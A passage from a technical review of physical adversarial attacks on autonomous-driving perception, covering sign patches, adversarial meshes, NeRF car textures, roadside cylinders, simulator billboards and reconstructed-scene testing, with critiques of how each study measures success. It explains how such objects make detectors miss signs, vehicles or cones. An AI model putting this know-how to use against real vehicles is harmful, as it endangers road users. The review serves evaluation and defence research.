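Stronger attacks were also possible. The team designed each patch with 50 photographs, and it had to work on all signs of one group. For the 100 sign types in the full REAP benchmark, they used only five photographs per patch, and the small patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 percentage points. An attacker targeting one stop sign could photograph it many times and design a patch for it alone. As an upper limit, Hingun and colleagues designed a new patch for every picture, which raised the ASR against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN from 5.1% to 16.0%. No real attacker could do this, because it requires knowing the exact picture in advance.

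The main results use DPatch, an attack from 2018, because it did well against the adversarially trained detectors. Against the undefended YOLOF, the RP2 attack reached 48.0%, compared with 38.9% for DPatch. The results also changed considerably between versions of the paper, as the team revised the attack, the confidence thresholds and the relighting percentiles. Against Faster R-CNN, the small patch succeeded on 2.5% of octagons in the earlier version and 27.7% in the final one.

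The grouping in REAP-S also favours the detector. If a patch makes a round 30 km/h sign look like a round 80 km/h sign, REAP-S counts the sign as correctly detected because both are circles. When a patch covered the whole sign, the adversarially trained DINO still put about a third of the signs in the right group, apparently by their outlines. With the full benchmark's 100 sign types, the same attack succeeded on 78% of signs.

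Other choices favour the attacker, who had full access to each detector and designed one set of patches with the same rendering program used in the test. The team also trained the detectors without data augmentation, the usual practice of varying the training images, and expects that augmentation would make them more robust. The tables include no results for blank or random patches, so some attacks may have succeeded simply because the patch covered part of the sign.

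Adversarial training looks like a very good defence in these results, though they may overstate how well it works. The adversarially trained DINO missed 6.1% of unpatched signs but only 1.1% of signs with the small patch. It may have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign, which would not help against a different kind of patch. Hingun and colleagues also suspect that the training overfits to the attack, although they found no evidence that it merely makes better patches harder to find.

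### Newer attacks and defences

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) challenges the assumption that an effective patch has to be conspicuous, though it does not repeat the test. Its method limits how much each pixel may change and uses an approximation to account for the distortions of a real camera when designing the patch. In an object detection test, the resulting patches reduced average precision to 4.22%. Hingun and colleagues had suggested studying large patches with this kind of limit. If the result also holds for road signs, it would greatly weaken their argument that people would notice the large patches.

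*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes patches designed against two detectors at once. The patches also worked against detectors not used in their design, and they still worked when printed. Newer attacks may therefore need less knowledge of the car's software than the REAP tests assumed.

*Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) includes a small test with a printed patch. The researchers stuck two paper bars, designed with RP2, on a real 35 mph speed-limit sign, covering about 19% of it. Four ordinary classifiers, tested on photographs from four distances between 0.76 and 4.58 metres, misclassified the sign in 10 of 16 cases. The proposed defence reduced this to 4. The error rate without the defence is broadly in line with the high rates REAP-S gives for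 small signs with similar coverage, but the test did not involve locating the sign in a street scene, and all the photographs show a single sign at close range.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) is the largest recent comparison of defences, testing 11 of them against 13 attacks on 11 detectors. It covers pedestrians, so it cannot confirm or refute the REAP results for road signs.

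REAP also does not measure how a patch performs as a car approaches a sign. The Mapillary photographs do not include camera specifications or distances to the signs, so an evaluator cannot tell which failures happened while a car still had time to brake. The ASR is an average over thousands of different signs, most of which appear only once. *AdvScene* instead tests one fixed patch under many viewing conditions.

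## Rendering three-dimensional objects into recorded frames

A single perspective mapping can put a patch on a road sign because the sign is flat. A traffic cone or a parked car has several sides, and a camera can't capture all of them at once. To insert such an object into a recording, an evaluator needs a 3D model of it and a renderer, a program that computes how the model would look from a given camera.

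### What a flat overlay cannot show

Suppose a box 0.9 metres wide, high and deep stands at the roadside, with its centre 3 metres to the right of a nuScenes camera's axis. When the box's front is 20 metres ahead, the front is 57 pixels wide in the image and the side facing the road takes up another 7. At 6 metres, the front is 190 pixels wide and the side 70. A homography can enlarge and slant a picture of the front, but it can't add the side.

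Solid objects also hide parts of themselves. The seat of a bench covers some of its legs, and the covered part changes as the camera moves. Each side receives a different amount of light, too. REAP's relighting formula applies the same two numbers to a whole patch, which would leave the sunny and shaded sides of a box equally bright.

The object must also be rendered consistently across neighbouring cameras on the same car. Zhu and colleagues ensured this for flat patches, but a solid object also shows each camera a slightly different part of its surface. If two cameras are half a metre apart, their viewing directions to an object 3 metres away differ by up to 10°, so each captures a strip of the surface that the other misses.

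### From a mesh to pixels

A mesh describes a surface as many small triangles. It lists the positions of the corners, called vertices, and which three vertices form each triangle. A texture, an image wrapped around the surface, supplies the colours. The renderer then works through these steps:

1. It rotates and shifts all the vertices to where the object should stand in the world.
2. It projects each vertex into the image, using the same camera matrices as for the corners of a sign.
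3. For each pixel, it finds the triangles that cover it and keeps the nearest, so the object hides its own far side.
4. It looks up that triangle's colour in the texture.
5. It adjusts the colour for the light. A simple rule multiplies it by a + d cos φ, where a is the light from all directions, d is the direct light and φ is the angle between the direct light and the line at right angles to the surface. With a = 0.4 and d = 0.6, a surface that squarely faces the sun keeps its full colour, one turned 60° away keeps 70%, and one facing away gets only the 40% from a.
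6. It blends the result into the photograph with a mask, as for a flat patch.

An ordinary renderer gives no hint of how to change the object to affect a detector. If a vertex moves by a tenth of a pixel, most pixels stay the same and a few at the triangle's edge jump to a new colour. The slope is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps. A differentiable renderer replaces the jumps with gradual changes. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) describes how one such program, the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, does this by linear interpolation. The chain rule then links the detector's output to the object:

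∂(score)/∂(texture) = ∂(score)/∂(image) × ∂(image)/∂(texture)

Differentiation gives how much a small change of colour at each spot on the surface would raise or lower the detector's confidence. The same calculation works for vertex positions. A mesh with 1,642 vertices has 4,926 coordinates, and measuring the effect of each by trial would take 4,926 extra renderings and detector runs, whereas differentiation gives all the effects in one backward pass.

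### The first adversarial meshes

In *MeshAdv*, Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018) used this method to change the shape or colour of objects such as aeroplanes and chairs. With the camera and light fixed, they could make two image classifiers assign almost any other label they chose to almost any object.

The shapes worked less often once the camera moved. A shape designed for 15 views within a 15° range worked on 79% of new views from that range. With 15 views spread over 60°, the figure was 48%, and with only 5 views it was 28%. SysAdv's patches had a similar problem with wide ranges of size.

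Self-driving cars often carry a lidar as well as cameras, and a printed pattern barely affects a lidar. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore changed only an object's shape, which affects both sensors. It defined the object's mesh in the lidar's coordinates, simulated the laser points that would land on it, and used the calibration between the sensors to render the same mesh into the camera image, so the object appeared in the same place in both recordings.

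The team inserted a traffic cone, a bench and a toy car into 100 scenes from the KITTI driving dataset, 7 metres ahead of the car. They used only scenes in which the models detected the unmodified object, and counted a success only if both the camera model and the lidar model missed the altered one. The attack succeeded in every scene with the cone or bench and in at least 91% of scenes with the toy car. In a driving simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and the normal cone in none.

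In control tests, denting a cone wasn't enough on its own. Random dents of about the same average size worked in 8% of scenes, and a gradient-free search that tried 2,000 altered cones per scene worked in 9%.

### Checking the meshes with printed objects

Cao and colleagues then printed a 75-centimetre adversarial cube and drove a lidar-equipped car around it on a quiet road. The lidar model detected an ordinary box of the same size in 84 of 99 frames and the adversarial cube in 1 of 108. They lost access to the car before they could repeat the test with a camera.

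For the camera, they built a miniature road in the laboratory from printed sheets of A4 paper and printed the cone at 1:6.67 scale. They recorded the scene with an iPhone and a smaller lidar, and enlarged the lidar's measurements to full scale. The models detected the normal cone at 19 of 20 positions, and both missed the adversarial cone at 18 of those 19.

The miniature is a reasonable test of the shape. A 3.3-centimetre dent becomes about 5 millimetres at this scale, 13 times the printer's stated precision. But the test covers few viewing conditions. All 20 positions lay within a 6-by-6-centimetre area, equivalent to 40 by 40 centimetres on the road. The team chose this area because the models detected the normal cone best there. The distance corresponded to 3 to 3.5 metres, well inside the 7 metres that Cao and colleagues give as the braking distance from 25 mph. A car at that speed that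 had not already begun braking would therefore hit the cone even if it detected it there.

The two tests also don't show how well the rendering predicts a physical result. The team designed the miniature cone for the laboratory background and tested it at less than half the distance used in KITTI. The success rates are similar, but they come from different objects in different scenes.

### A car made of colour and density

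Li, Lian and Chen (2023), in *Adv3D*, replaced the mesh with a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a neural network that takes a point in space and returns a colour and a density, which is high inside an object and zero in empty air. To render a pixel, the program follows a line from the camera and samples points along it. The pixel's colour is

C = Σ<sub>k</sub> T<sub>k</sub> (1 − exp(−τ<sub>k</sub>δ<sub>k</sub>)) c<sub>k</sub>

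where c<sub>k</sub> and τ<sub>k</sub> are the colour and density at sample k, δ<sub>k</sub> is the distance to the next sample, and T<sub>k</sub> is the share of light that gets past all the earlier samples. If the first sample blocks 30% of the light and the next blocks 90% of the remainder, their colours get weights of 0.30 and 0.63, leaving 0.07 for whatever is behind them. The formula has no sudden jumps, so it is differentiable without an approximation at the edges.

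Li, Lian and Chen took a realistic car from an existing generator of 3D vehicles, kept its shape and designed a texture that lowered a detector's confidence in every object in the image, including the car. For each frame, they chose a random position and heading on the ground ahead, rendered the car and pasted it into the nuScenes image. They tested the finished texture on recordings they had not used to design it.

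The adversarial car lowered the NDS of six detectors by 27% to 41%. The most useful result is a control for BEVDet with the same car inserted in its ordinary texture. The table also gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Inserted into the frames | NDS | mAP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.382 | 0.307 |
| Car with ordinary texture | 0.302 | 0.234 |
| Car with an adversarial front, side or rear | 0.265–0.268 | 0.148–0.151 |
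| Car with adversarial texture all over | 0.224 | 0.132 |

The ordinary car accounts for about half of the largest drop in NDS. Part of that share is realistic, because a physical car would also block the view of other cars. The rest comes from the scoring, which counts a correct detection of the inserted car as false because the nuScenes annotations don't list it.

The method also pastes the car on top of everything in the photograph, even real vehicles nearer to the camera. Li, Lian and Chen acknowledge that the car's lighting doesn't match the scene, and present their real-world reproduction only in a video. *Adv3D* showed how to insert a solid object at any angle, but it did not measure whether a printed version would have the same effect.

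### An object beside the target

*The Meeseeks Mesh* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) returned to meshes and fixed several of these problems. A revised version, *SABER* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR. It replaced the earlier text under the same preprint number and added two authors and a physical test.

The attacker places an object next to other vehicles without altering them. The object starts as a plain cylinder 2 metres high and 60 centimetres across. The program uses a target vehicle's annotated 3D box to place the cylinder at ground level, 10 centimetres from the rear right corner. To find one design that works in all scenes, it then adjusts the cylinder's texture and moves each vertex by up to 10 centimetres until detectors miss or misplace the nearby vehicles.

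The program renders the cylinder separately for each of the six nuScenes cameras, placing it at the same position in the world each time. For detectors that also use earlier frames, it keeps the cylinder at that position in the earlier images. The position is consistent only across the images that the detector receives together, because the program takes it from the target's current box. If the target is driving at 25 mph, the cylinder will be 5.6 metres further down the road at the next keyframe.

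### Hiding the object behind real vehicles

Li and colleagues' program uses two steps to find real objects that should hide the cylinder. It first checks whether the rectangle around an annotated object overlaps the rectangle around the cylinder in the image. If they overlap, it switches to a top-down view and draws the smallest convex shape that contains the camera and the cylinder. If the object's ground outline touches this shape, the program treats the object as blocking the cylinder.

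Comparing distances alone would sometimes misidentify a vehicle as an obstruction, because a vehicle can be nearer to the camera than the cylinder without standing in front of it. When the program finds an obstruction, a segmentation model called SAM 2 traces its outline in the photograph, and the program removes that area from the cylinder's mask. Where several cylinders overlap, the program draws the farthest first.

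The traced outline fits a vehicle much more closely than its 3D box does, and the same method would work for flat signs. But it only accounts for annotated objects, so a cylinder placed behind a tree, a wall or a lamp post would be drawn in front of it.

The table shows detectors' scores with the plain cylinders and with the adversarial ones. The ASR here is the relative drop in the number of vehicles detected when adversarial cylinders replace the plain ones. A detection counts if its box overlaps the true one by at least 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, even if the label is wrong.

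| Detector | Occlusion handled | NDS, plain | NDS, adversarial | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEVDet | No | 0.358 | 0.210 | 61.3% |
| BEVDet | Yes | 0.373 | 0.268 | 44.7% |
| BEVDet4D | No | 0.416 | 0.276 | 32.1% |
| BEVDet4D | Yes | 0.430 | 0.339 | 44.1% |
| BEVFormer | No | 0.459 | 0.288 | 46.3% |
| BEVFormer | Yes | 0.468 | 0.338 | 32.5% |

Handling occlusion reduced the drop in NDS by between a quarter and a third for all three detectors. Studies that paste objects over everything else probably overstate the objects' effect by a similar amount or more. The ASR for BEVDet4D moved the other way, which is hard to reconcile with its NDS.

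Plain cylinders were a good baseline. BEVDet scores 0.394 without any cylinder, so with occlusion handled, the plain cylinders account for only about a sixth of the total drop. A bollard covers far less of the scene than *Adv3D*'s car. But because the baseline is plain, the comparison can't show how much a random, colourful pattern would have lowered the score.

### How many objects, and how far away

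The scores come from scenes with many adversarial objects. Li and colleagues used at most four cylinders per image during the design, because of memory limits, but 15 in the tests. In a separate test, they placed the cylinders at random instead of next to vehicles and did not handle occlusion. One cylinder lowered BEVDet's NDS from 0.387 to 0.343. The ASR was 17.5% with one cylinder and 79.3% with ten. A single object is therefore likely to have much less effect than the main table suggests.

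The exact gap between the object and the target has little effect on the ASR. A cylinder designed for a gap of half a metre had an ASR of 45.2% at 10 centimetres and 40.4% at 3 metres. The target's distance from the car's cameras has a much larger effect. The ASR was 36.6% for vehicles within 20 metres, 78.1% between 20 and 40 metres, and 92.9% between 40 and 60 metres.

At 40 metres, the cylinder is only about 8 pixels wide in BEVDet's input, so the high rate at long range probably reflects weak detections that are easy to disturb, rather than a pattern that is especially clear in the image. The lowest of the three rates is the most relevant in town traffic, because a car braking hard from 35 mph stops within about 20 metres.

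Nearly all of the effect came from colour. In a test without occlusion handling, changing only the cylinder's shape lowered BEVDet's NDS from 0.358 to 0.351, while changing only its colour lowered it to 0.214. Cao and colleagues succeeded by changing shape alone, but they were trying to prevent detection of the object itself rather than the vehicles around it. In physical tests, a method that relies on colour also depends on the ink and lighting.

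### Imitating six cameras with one

BEVDet needs images from all six cameras. Li and colleagues had only one suitable camera, so they marked a regular hexagon on the ground and photographed the scene from each corner, facing a different direction each time. They took six more photographs from slightly different positions to help a program estimate the camera positions, then corrected the estimates using measured positions and checks by eye.

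This is a simple way to produce images with consistent geometry, but nothing in the scene may move while someone carries the tripod from corner to corner. The test therefore covers only parked vehicles and a stationary observer. It can't show how the effect changes during an approach, or how a detector that uses earlier frames would respond.

For the printed version, the team kept the shape fixed and designed only the texture. In the final stage, they varied the brightness of the rendering around a base value for night, clear weather or rain, and penalised abrupt colour changes. These restrictions barely weakened the attack in the digital test, where BEVDet's NDS was 0.214 with the printable design and 0.210 with the original.

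In the photographs, BEVDet misplaced nearby vehicles, sometimes missed them, and reported vehicles that weren't there. An object visible only to the right-hand camera also disturbed predictions on the left. In one scene, the object made BEVDet report a false car at one orientation and was itself mistaken for two pedestrians at another. The rotation test is a good reason to use a full 3D model, since a flat overlay has only one side.

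For the physical test, Li and colleagues show example images, with a plain object for comparison, but give no success rates. They report that the printed object worked less well than the digital one and attribute this mainly to printer inks, which can't reproduce every colour on a screen. That is plausible for an attack that relies on colour, but they didn't test it, for example by photographing the printed colours and rendering the object with them.

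### Meshes and radiance fields compared

A mesh is easier to fabricate because it has a definite surface. Cao and colleagues could check theirs for holes and 3D-print it, although a full-size one-metre cone would have needed an industrial printer. A smooth cylinder is even easier to make, because a flat printed sheet 1.9 metres wide and 2 metres high wraps around it without stretching. The texture in *Adv3D* is part of a generated car, so an attacker would have to fit it to the panels of a real one.

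With a mesh, the evaluator can also set the direction and strength of the light for each scene, if they can estimate both from the photograph. Xiao and colleagues did this for one outdoor photograph with a program that estimates the light from the sky. *Adv3D*'s radiance field has no separate light setting, so its car keeps the lighting stored in its colours in every scene. A radiance field can still look more natural than a simple mesh, since it learns its colours from images of realistic cars.

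Neither method, as used in these studies, adds the object's shadow to the road, because the blending step changes only the pixels that the object covers. With the sun 30° above the horizon, a 2-metre cylinder would cast a shadow about 3.5 metres long, but the road beside the inserted cylinder stays bright. A nearby truck's shadow doesn't fall on the cylinder either.

Both methods require a lot of computation. Designing one cylinder took 14 hours for BEVDet and 57 hours for BEVFormer on eight graphics processors. Li, Lian and Chen argue that radiance fields give more accurate and efficient gradients than mesh renderers, but they found that their own method required too much computation to design a new texture at every step of adversarial training. Inserting a finished design into test images takes much less computation with either method.

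### A realistic picture and a correct prediction

An inserted object can look convincing and still affect a detector differently from the real one. Xiao and colleagues came closest to isolating this problem, although they made no physical objects. They took meshes that almost always fooled a classifier in their fast renderer and rendered them again, with the same camera and light settings, in Mitsuba, a slower program that also models light bouncing between surfaces. The classifiers then gave a wrong label only about 60% of the time, and seldom the label the attack was meant to produce.

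Mitsuba's more realistic images don't guarantee that 60% is the right prediction for a fabricated object. Random variation during design may matter more than realistic rendering. When the team varied the estimated camera position and light while designing the mesh, they got the exact label they wanted in a Mitsuba scene whose light they could only estimate roughly.

Cao and colleagues used a measure of visual similarity to compare a rendered normal cone with a rendered adversarial cone, and asked 105 people how suspicious the cones looked. Both tests concern whether a driver would notice the attack. Neither compares a rendering with a photograph, so they don't show how realistic the renderings are.

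That comparison requires a matched capture, which pairs a photograph of the printed object with a rendering from the same camera position. The hexagon set-up already provides known camera positions and a static scene. The evaluator would also photograph the scene without any object, render the cylinder into those pictures, and run BEVDet on both the renderings and the photographs of the printed cylinder. In *The Meeseeks Mesh*, Li and colleagues noticed that even an inserted plain object shifted some predictions slightly, and they suspected a mismatch in lighting or rendering. Repeating the comparison with a plain cylinder would test this. If the real plain cylinder caused no such shift, the rendering would be the cause.

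## Rendering the object as part of a whole scene

An object drawn into a photograph casts no shadow on the road, and the program needs a separate step to hide it behind a passing van. Both problems are easier to solve if the program also draws the street, because it then has the position of everything in the scene. The evaluator can also move the camera to places where no real camera has been. The street can come from a driving simulator, where artists built it, or from a reconstruction of a real place from camera recordings. A simulator gives the evaluator more control, but a reconstruction looks more like the images used to train detectors.

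### A patch on a billboard in a simulated town

*CARLA-GEAR* (Nesti, Rossolini and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for such tests in CARLA, a driving simulator that runs on the Unreal game engine. The team places patches on roadside billboards or on the back of a truck. To design a patch, they collect 100 pictures of the bare surface from different positions. The simulator supplies the exact positions of the camera and the billboard, so a program can project the pattern into those pictures by camera-based rendering and adjust it. The team then loads the finished pattern into the simulator as a surface texture, and the game engine draws it together with the rest of the street.

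The tool is particularly good at producing controls. For each location, it generates 50 images with the adversarial patch, 50 with a random pattern and 50 with no patch. All three sets use the same random seed, so they contain the same cars, pedestrians and camera positions. An evaluator can therefore subtract the effect of having a colourful billboard in view, which is hard to do on a real street.

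The patch's effect depended heavily on location. For DDRNet, a model that assigns a label to every pixel, the patch had little measured effect in 6 of the 10 situations. Object detectors' scores barely changed, even where example images showed obvious errors. Nesti and colleagues partly blame the simulator's labels, which are often too fine-grained to give a fair score.

These patches are also far larger than anything on a road sign. One measures 3.7 by 7.4 metres, almost 50 times the area of the square around a 0.75-metre stop sign. The tool could test smaller patches, but the published results give little information about them.

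The artificial look of the town is harder to fix. Nesti and colleagues had to adjust three of the models to simulator images before testing them, so those were no longer exactly the models trained on real streets. They acknowledge this gap, and also that CARLA's towns are not varied enough for a comprehensive test.

### Patches added after the frame is finished

Many simulator tests paste the pattern over a plain panel in each finished frame instead of loading it into the game engine. *ALLUDE*, published in July 2026, objects that small placement errors make the pattern shift between frames, and that the scene's light and weather affect the panel but not the pattern that replaces it.

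*ALLUDE* argues that the shifting appearance makes attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are. The paper shows example frames but doesn't test the same patch with and without the shifts, so the size of the distortion is unknown. Its direction is also unclear, since a misplaced corner could spoil a carefully tuned pattern as easily as help it. The objection about lighting has better support, because REAP's patches became much more effective without relighting.

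*ALLUDE* instead designs textures with a differentiable renderer and loads them into Unreal Engine. In one experiment, the team covered a simulated car with different textures and ran DETR, a 2020 detector. The table gives average precision for the car, where 1 is best and 0 means the detector never found it. The first three columns use a fixed, raised camera, and the last three use a moving camera at noon in clear weather.

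| Texture on the car | Clear noon | Night | Heavy fog | Flyover | Tight orbit | Wide orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| RAUCA, an earlier attack | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| ALLUDE's texture | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.95 |

The paper reports that its texture hides the car in all nine weather and lighting conditions. But random noise hid the car just as well at night and in heavy fog, and nearly as well at dusk and in moderate or heavy rain. The texture was clearly better than noise at noon and in lighter fog. When the camera moved, the texture was no better than noise, although RAUCA still outperformed noise.

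A broader experiment sampled 100 combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and design method, with a new texture for each. In 14 of them, the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack succeeded in 40 of the other 86. Success rates varied by camera path, from 78% for the fixed, raised camera to 20% for the flyover. Each texture was designed under the conditions it was tested in, so a single texture used across all conditions would probably do worse. None of the tests included a printed object, so they don't show how far these rates apply outside the simulator.

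### Streets reconstructed from recordings

3D Gaussian splatting reconstructs a scene from photographs as many small coloured blobs, which a program can render from new viewpoints. *Diffusion-guided Generalizable Enhancer for Urban Scene Reconstruction* (Che, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which 14 numbers describe each blob: three each for position, size and colour, four for rotation and one for opacity.

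When the program projects a blob into the image, the blob becomes a soft-edged ellipse. Its opacity at pixel p is

α<sub>i</sub> = o<sub>i</sub> exp( −½ (p − μ<sub>i</sub>)<sup>T</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub><sup>−1</sup> (p − μ<sub>i</sub>) )

Here o<sub>i</sub> is the blob's opacity at its centre, μ<sub>i</sub> is the position of that centre in the image, and the matrix Σ<sub>i</sub> describes how wide and how tilted the ellipse is. One standard deviation from the centre, the opacity has fallen to 61% of o<sub>i</sub>, and at two it has fallen to 14%. The program sorts the blobs by depth and adds up their colours c<sub>i</sub> from front to back:

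C = Σ<sub>i</sub> α<sub>i</sub> c<sub>i</sub> Π<sub>j&lt;i</sub> (1 − α<sub>j</sub>)

The product is the share of light that gets past all the nearer blobs, as in a radiance field. But rendering is much faster because the program doesn't have to sample many points along every line of sight. To build a scene, the program typically starts with blobs at the lidar points, renders them from the recorded camera positions and adjusts the 14 numbers until the rendered images resemble the photographs.

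A single drive records a street from one path, so the reconstruction gets worse as the camera leaves that path. Che and colleagues measured this with FID, a score of how much a set of images differs statistically from real ones (lower is better). With ordinary splatting, FID rose from 83 at 1 metre to the side of the path to 232 at 5 metres. Their method, which uses an image-generating model to repair the new views, reduced these scores to 61 and 114.

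In a harder test, they reconstructed scenes from the front camera alone and rendered the front-left camera's view. Recall, the share of a detector's detections in the real images that it repeated in the rendered ones, was 0.38 with ordinary splatting and 0.61 with the repair. An approach to a sign in the recorded lane is much easier to render because the camera stays close to its recorded path.

Rendering errors can affect a detector even when the camera stays on the recorded path. *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?* (Lindström, Hess et al., 2024) used a radiance field to render nuScenes frames held out of the reconstruction, with no patches added. BEVFormer's mAP fell from 38.4 on the real frames to 29.1 on the rendered ones, and FCOS3D's fell from 32.2 to 13.5. The detectors' results on real and rendered frames also agreed less when the comparison included more distant objects.

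Reconstruction has improved since then, but the gap remains. In *DecoupleGS* (2026), a planner's average path error was 0.76 metres on real images and between 0.82 and 1.15 metres in four reconstruction-based simulators.

A detector may miss a sign in a reconstructed street because of the rendering rather than the patch. In their detection tests, Yuan and Zhang account for this by rendering every view with and without the patch and subtracting the failure rate without it from the failure rate with it. This removes the failures that rendering causes alone, but not those that rendering makes easier for the patch to cause. Suppose rendering lowers a clean sign's confidence score from 0.9 to 0.55. The sign still counts as detected at a threshold of 0.5, but a patch now has to lower the score by just over 0.05 to cause a miss, instead of just over 0.4.

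### Attaching a fixed patch to a surface

AdvScene, which Yuan and Zhang published in May 2026, tests an already designed patch in a reconstruction of a real place. The evaluator photographs the scene without the patch from many sides and builds the blobs. An existing attack method then generates the patch in one of these photographs, called the anchor view.

Only the anchor view shows the object with its patch, and many arrangements of blobs can reproduce a single picture. The program could, for example, wrongly put the pattern on a layer floating in front of the sign. If the layer were 10 centimetres in front, moving the camera from straight ahead to 45° would shift the pattern by 10 centimetres across the sign.

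To prevent this, the program recolours the blobs that already form the object's surface but doesn't move them. It then adds a dense set of new blobs to show the pattern's detail. These start on a plane fitted to the surface, and the program limits how far they can move from it. In the anchor view, the patch must match its designed appearance and everything else must match the clean scene. In other views the program has no patched image to match, so it only requires that nothing changes outside the area the patch blobs cover.

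The new blobs were essential. Without them, the average colour error inside the patch rose from 0.127 to 0.333. Removing the rules for keeping the patch on the surface had a much smaller measured effect, increasing the depth error in other views from 0.124 to 0.135.

### Seven scenes, photographed and rendered

Yuan and Zhang tested AdvScene with matched captures in seven scenes, each with one object. The objects were three road signs (stop, slow and speed limit), a book, a binder, an envelope and a laptop. Each scene had about 305 images. For every photograph of the printed patch, a program estimated the camera's position and rendered the reconstructed scene from there.

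The model was a Vision Transformer image classifier, and an attack succeeded if the model gave the label the attacker had chosen. For comparison, the researchers also pasted a flat copy of the patch onto the clean renderings. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) by distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
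| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |
| All images | All | 45.26% | 45.96% | 51.72% |

The paper's headline result is "99.30% aggregate ASR consistency", where consistency is 100% minus the difference between the two attack success rates (ASRs). AdvScene's overall error of 0.70 percentage points therefore gives 99.30%, and the overlay's error of 6.46 points gives 93.54%.

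This is a weak test because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the printed patch worked only in one half of the photographs and the rendered patch only in the other half, both rates would be 50% and the consistency would be 100%, even though every pair disagreed. A program that output 45% for any images would score 99.74% here, which is better than AdvScene. The researchers had matched pairs and could have counted how often the two outcomes agreed, but they report only the averages.

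Compared row by row, with equal weight for each row, AdvScene's rate differs from the printed patch's by 6.3 points on average, while the overlay's rate differs from the printed patch's by 19.0. Always guessing 45% would be off by about 20.5 points. AdvScene therefore predicts where the printed patch works, while this overlay predicts it hardly better than a constant guess.

Beyond 3 metres, the overlay is more accurate than AdvScene. Its rates are 11 and 12 points too low, while AdvScene's are 17 and 15 points too high. Yuan and Zhang acknowledge the overestimate and suggest that errors in the reconstruction and the camera position matter more when the object fills fewer pixels. The error barely affects the overall rates because few of the images were taken from that far away. If the eight rows cover all the images, the overall rates imply that less than about 12% were taken from beyond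 3 metres.

The most striking row is for distances under 1 metre and angles over 45°, where the printed patch worked only 0.19% of the time but the overlay predicted success in 59.85% of images. The paper attributes this gap to the overlay still facing the camera when the real patch would have been strongly slanted. Yet at 1 to 3 metres and the same angles, the printed patch worked 66.89% of the time, the highest rate in the table, so a steep angle can't fully explain the failure up close. The seven objects may be unevenly spread across the rows, in which case a single difficult object could explain much of the low rate. Results for each scene would show whether this happened.

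The overlay also seems poorly implemented. A homography fitted to four correctly projected corners makes a patch seen at 60° about half as wide, so it doesn't keep the patch facing the camera. For a flat patch on a flat sign, it should produce nearly the same outline as AdvScene. The comparison is therefore evidence against careless overlays, but it doesn't show how much better AdvScene would be than careful camera-based rendering. Reconstruction probably has a larger advantage for the background, which an overlay can't redraw from a new position.

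### From close-ups to traffic signs

Yuan and Zhang then used AdvScene on a much larger scale, in 59 reconstructions of everyday objects and 28 street scenes with traffic signs from the Waymo driving dataset. In each scene, they varied nine properties of the view, such as the camera's direction, its distance from the object and its zoom. They used 91 values for each property and three slightly altered versions of each value, which gives 2,457 views per scene, too many to photograph for every patch.

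The researchers varied the properties one at a time, starting from the anchor view. The results therefore show what happens when the camera moves back or to one side, but not when distance and angle change together, as they do on a real approach.

In the Waymo scenes, the patches were meant to make two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, miss the sign. They worked under favourable conditions, but their effect dropped faster than that of the everyday objects as the view changed. The two detectors also failed under different conditions, so a result for one is weak evidence about the other.

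The matched captures give limited support to these street results. They involved a classifier, which only has to label an image, whereas a detector must also find the sign. Most also came from within 3 metres. In a Waymo image, a 0.75-metre sign would be over 500 pixels wide at 3 metres but only 77 at 20 metres, so a driving system has to detect signs at the small sizes where the renderer is probably least accurate. Yuan and Zhang say they concentrate on near and medium distances for this reason. But they express distance in the street scenes as a multiple of the anchor distance, and without the anchor distances in metres, readers can't tell from the curves whether a patch works in the system-critical range.

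None of these rates can be assumed to hold when a patch is moved to a new scene. When the researchers put a patch designed for an object in one scene on the same kind of object in another, its success rate fell almost to the level without a patch. These attacks aimed at one chosen label, which is harder than making a detector miss an object. Still, a patch designed for one photograph of a book may work on hardly any other books.

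### Pedestrians who move through the scene

AdvScene handles flat patches in mostly static scenes, which excludes clothing. *MotionPatch*, from November 2026, adds walking people to reconstructed streets in order to design and test a pattern for their clothes. The team designed the pattern in 70 scenes reconstructed from Waymo camera images and lidar, then tested it in 18 others and in 10 scenes each from nuScenes and Argoverse 2, another driving dataset.

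The pedestrians are 14 digital figures, each made from a single photograph of a person. Each figure consists of blobs attached to a body model, so it can take any pose from a library of recorded human movements. The library supplies the limb movements, but the routes are annotated manually. A person draws each pedestrian's path on a top-down view of the scene, and someone checks it. At every frame, the program moves the figure to the next point on the path and turns it in the marked direction. Because the annotation is in three dimensions, one path gives the correct position and size in all the camera views.

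At each pixel, the program compares the depth of the pedestrian with that of the reconstructed street and keeps the nearer surface. Trees, walls and lamp posts can therefore hide the pedestrian, as vehicles can, whereas only annotated objects could hide the cylinder in the earlier mesh study. The result depends on the reconstruction's depth being right, which is least certain at thin objects and edges.

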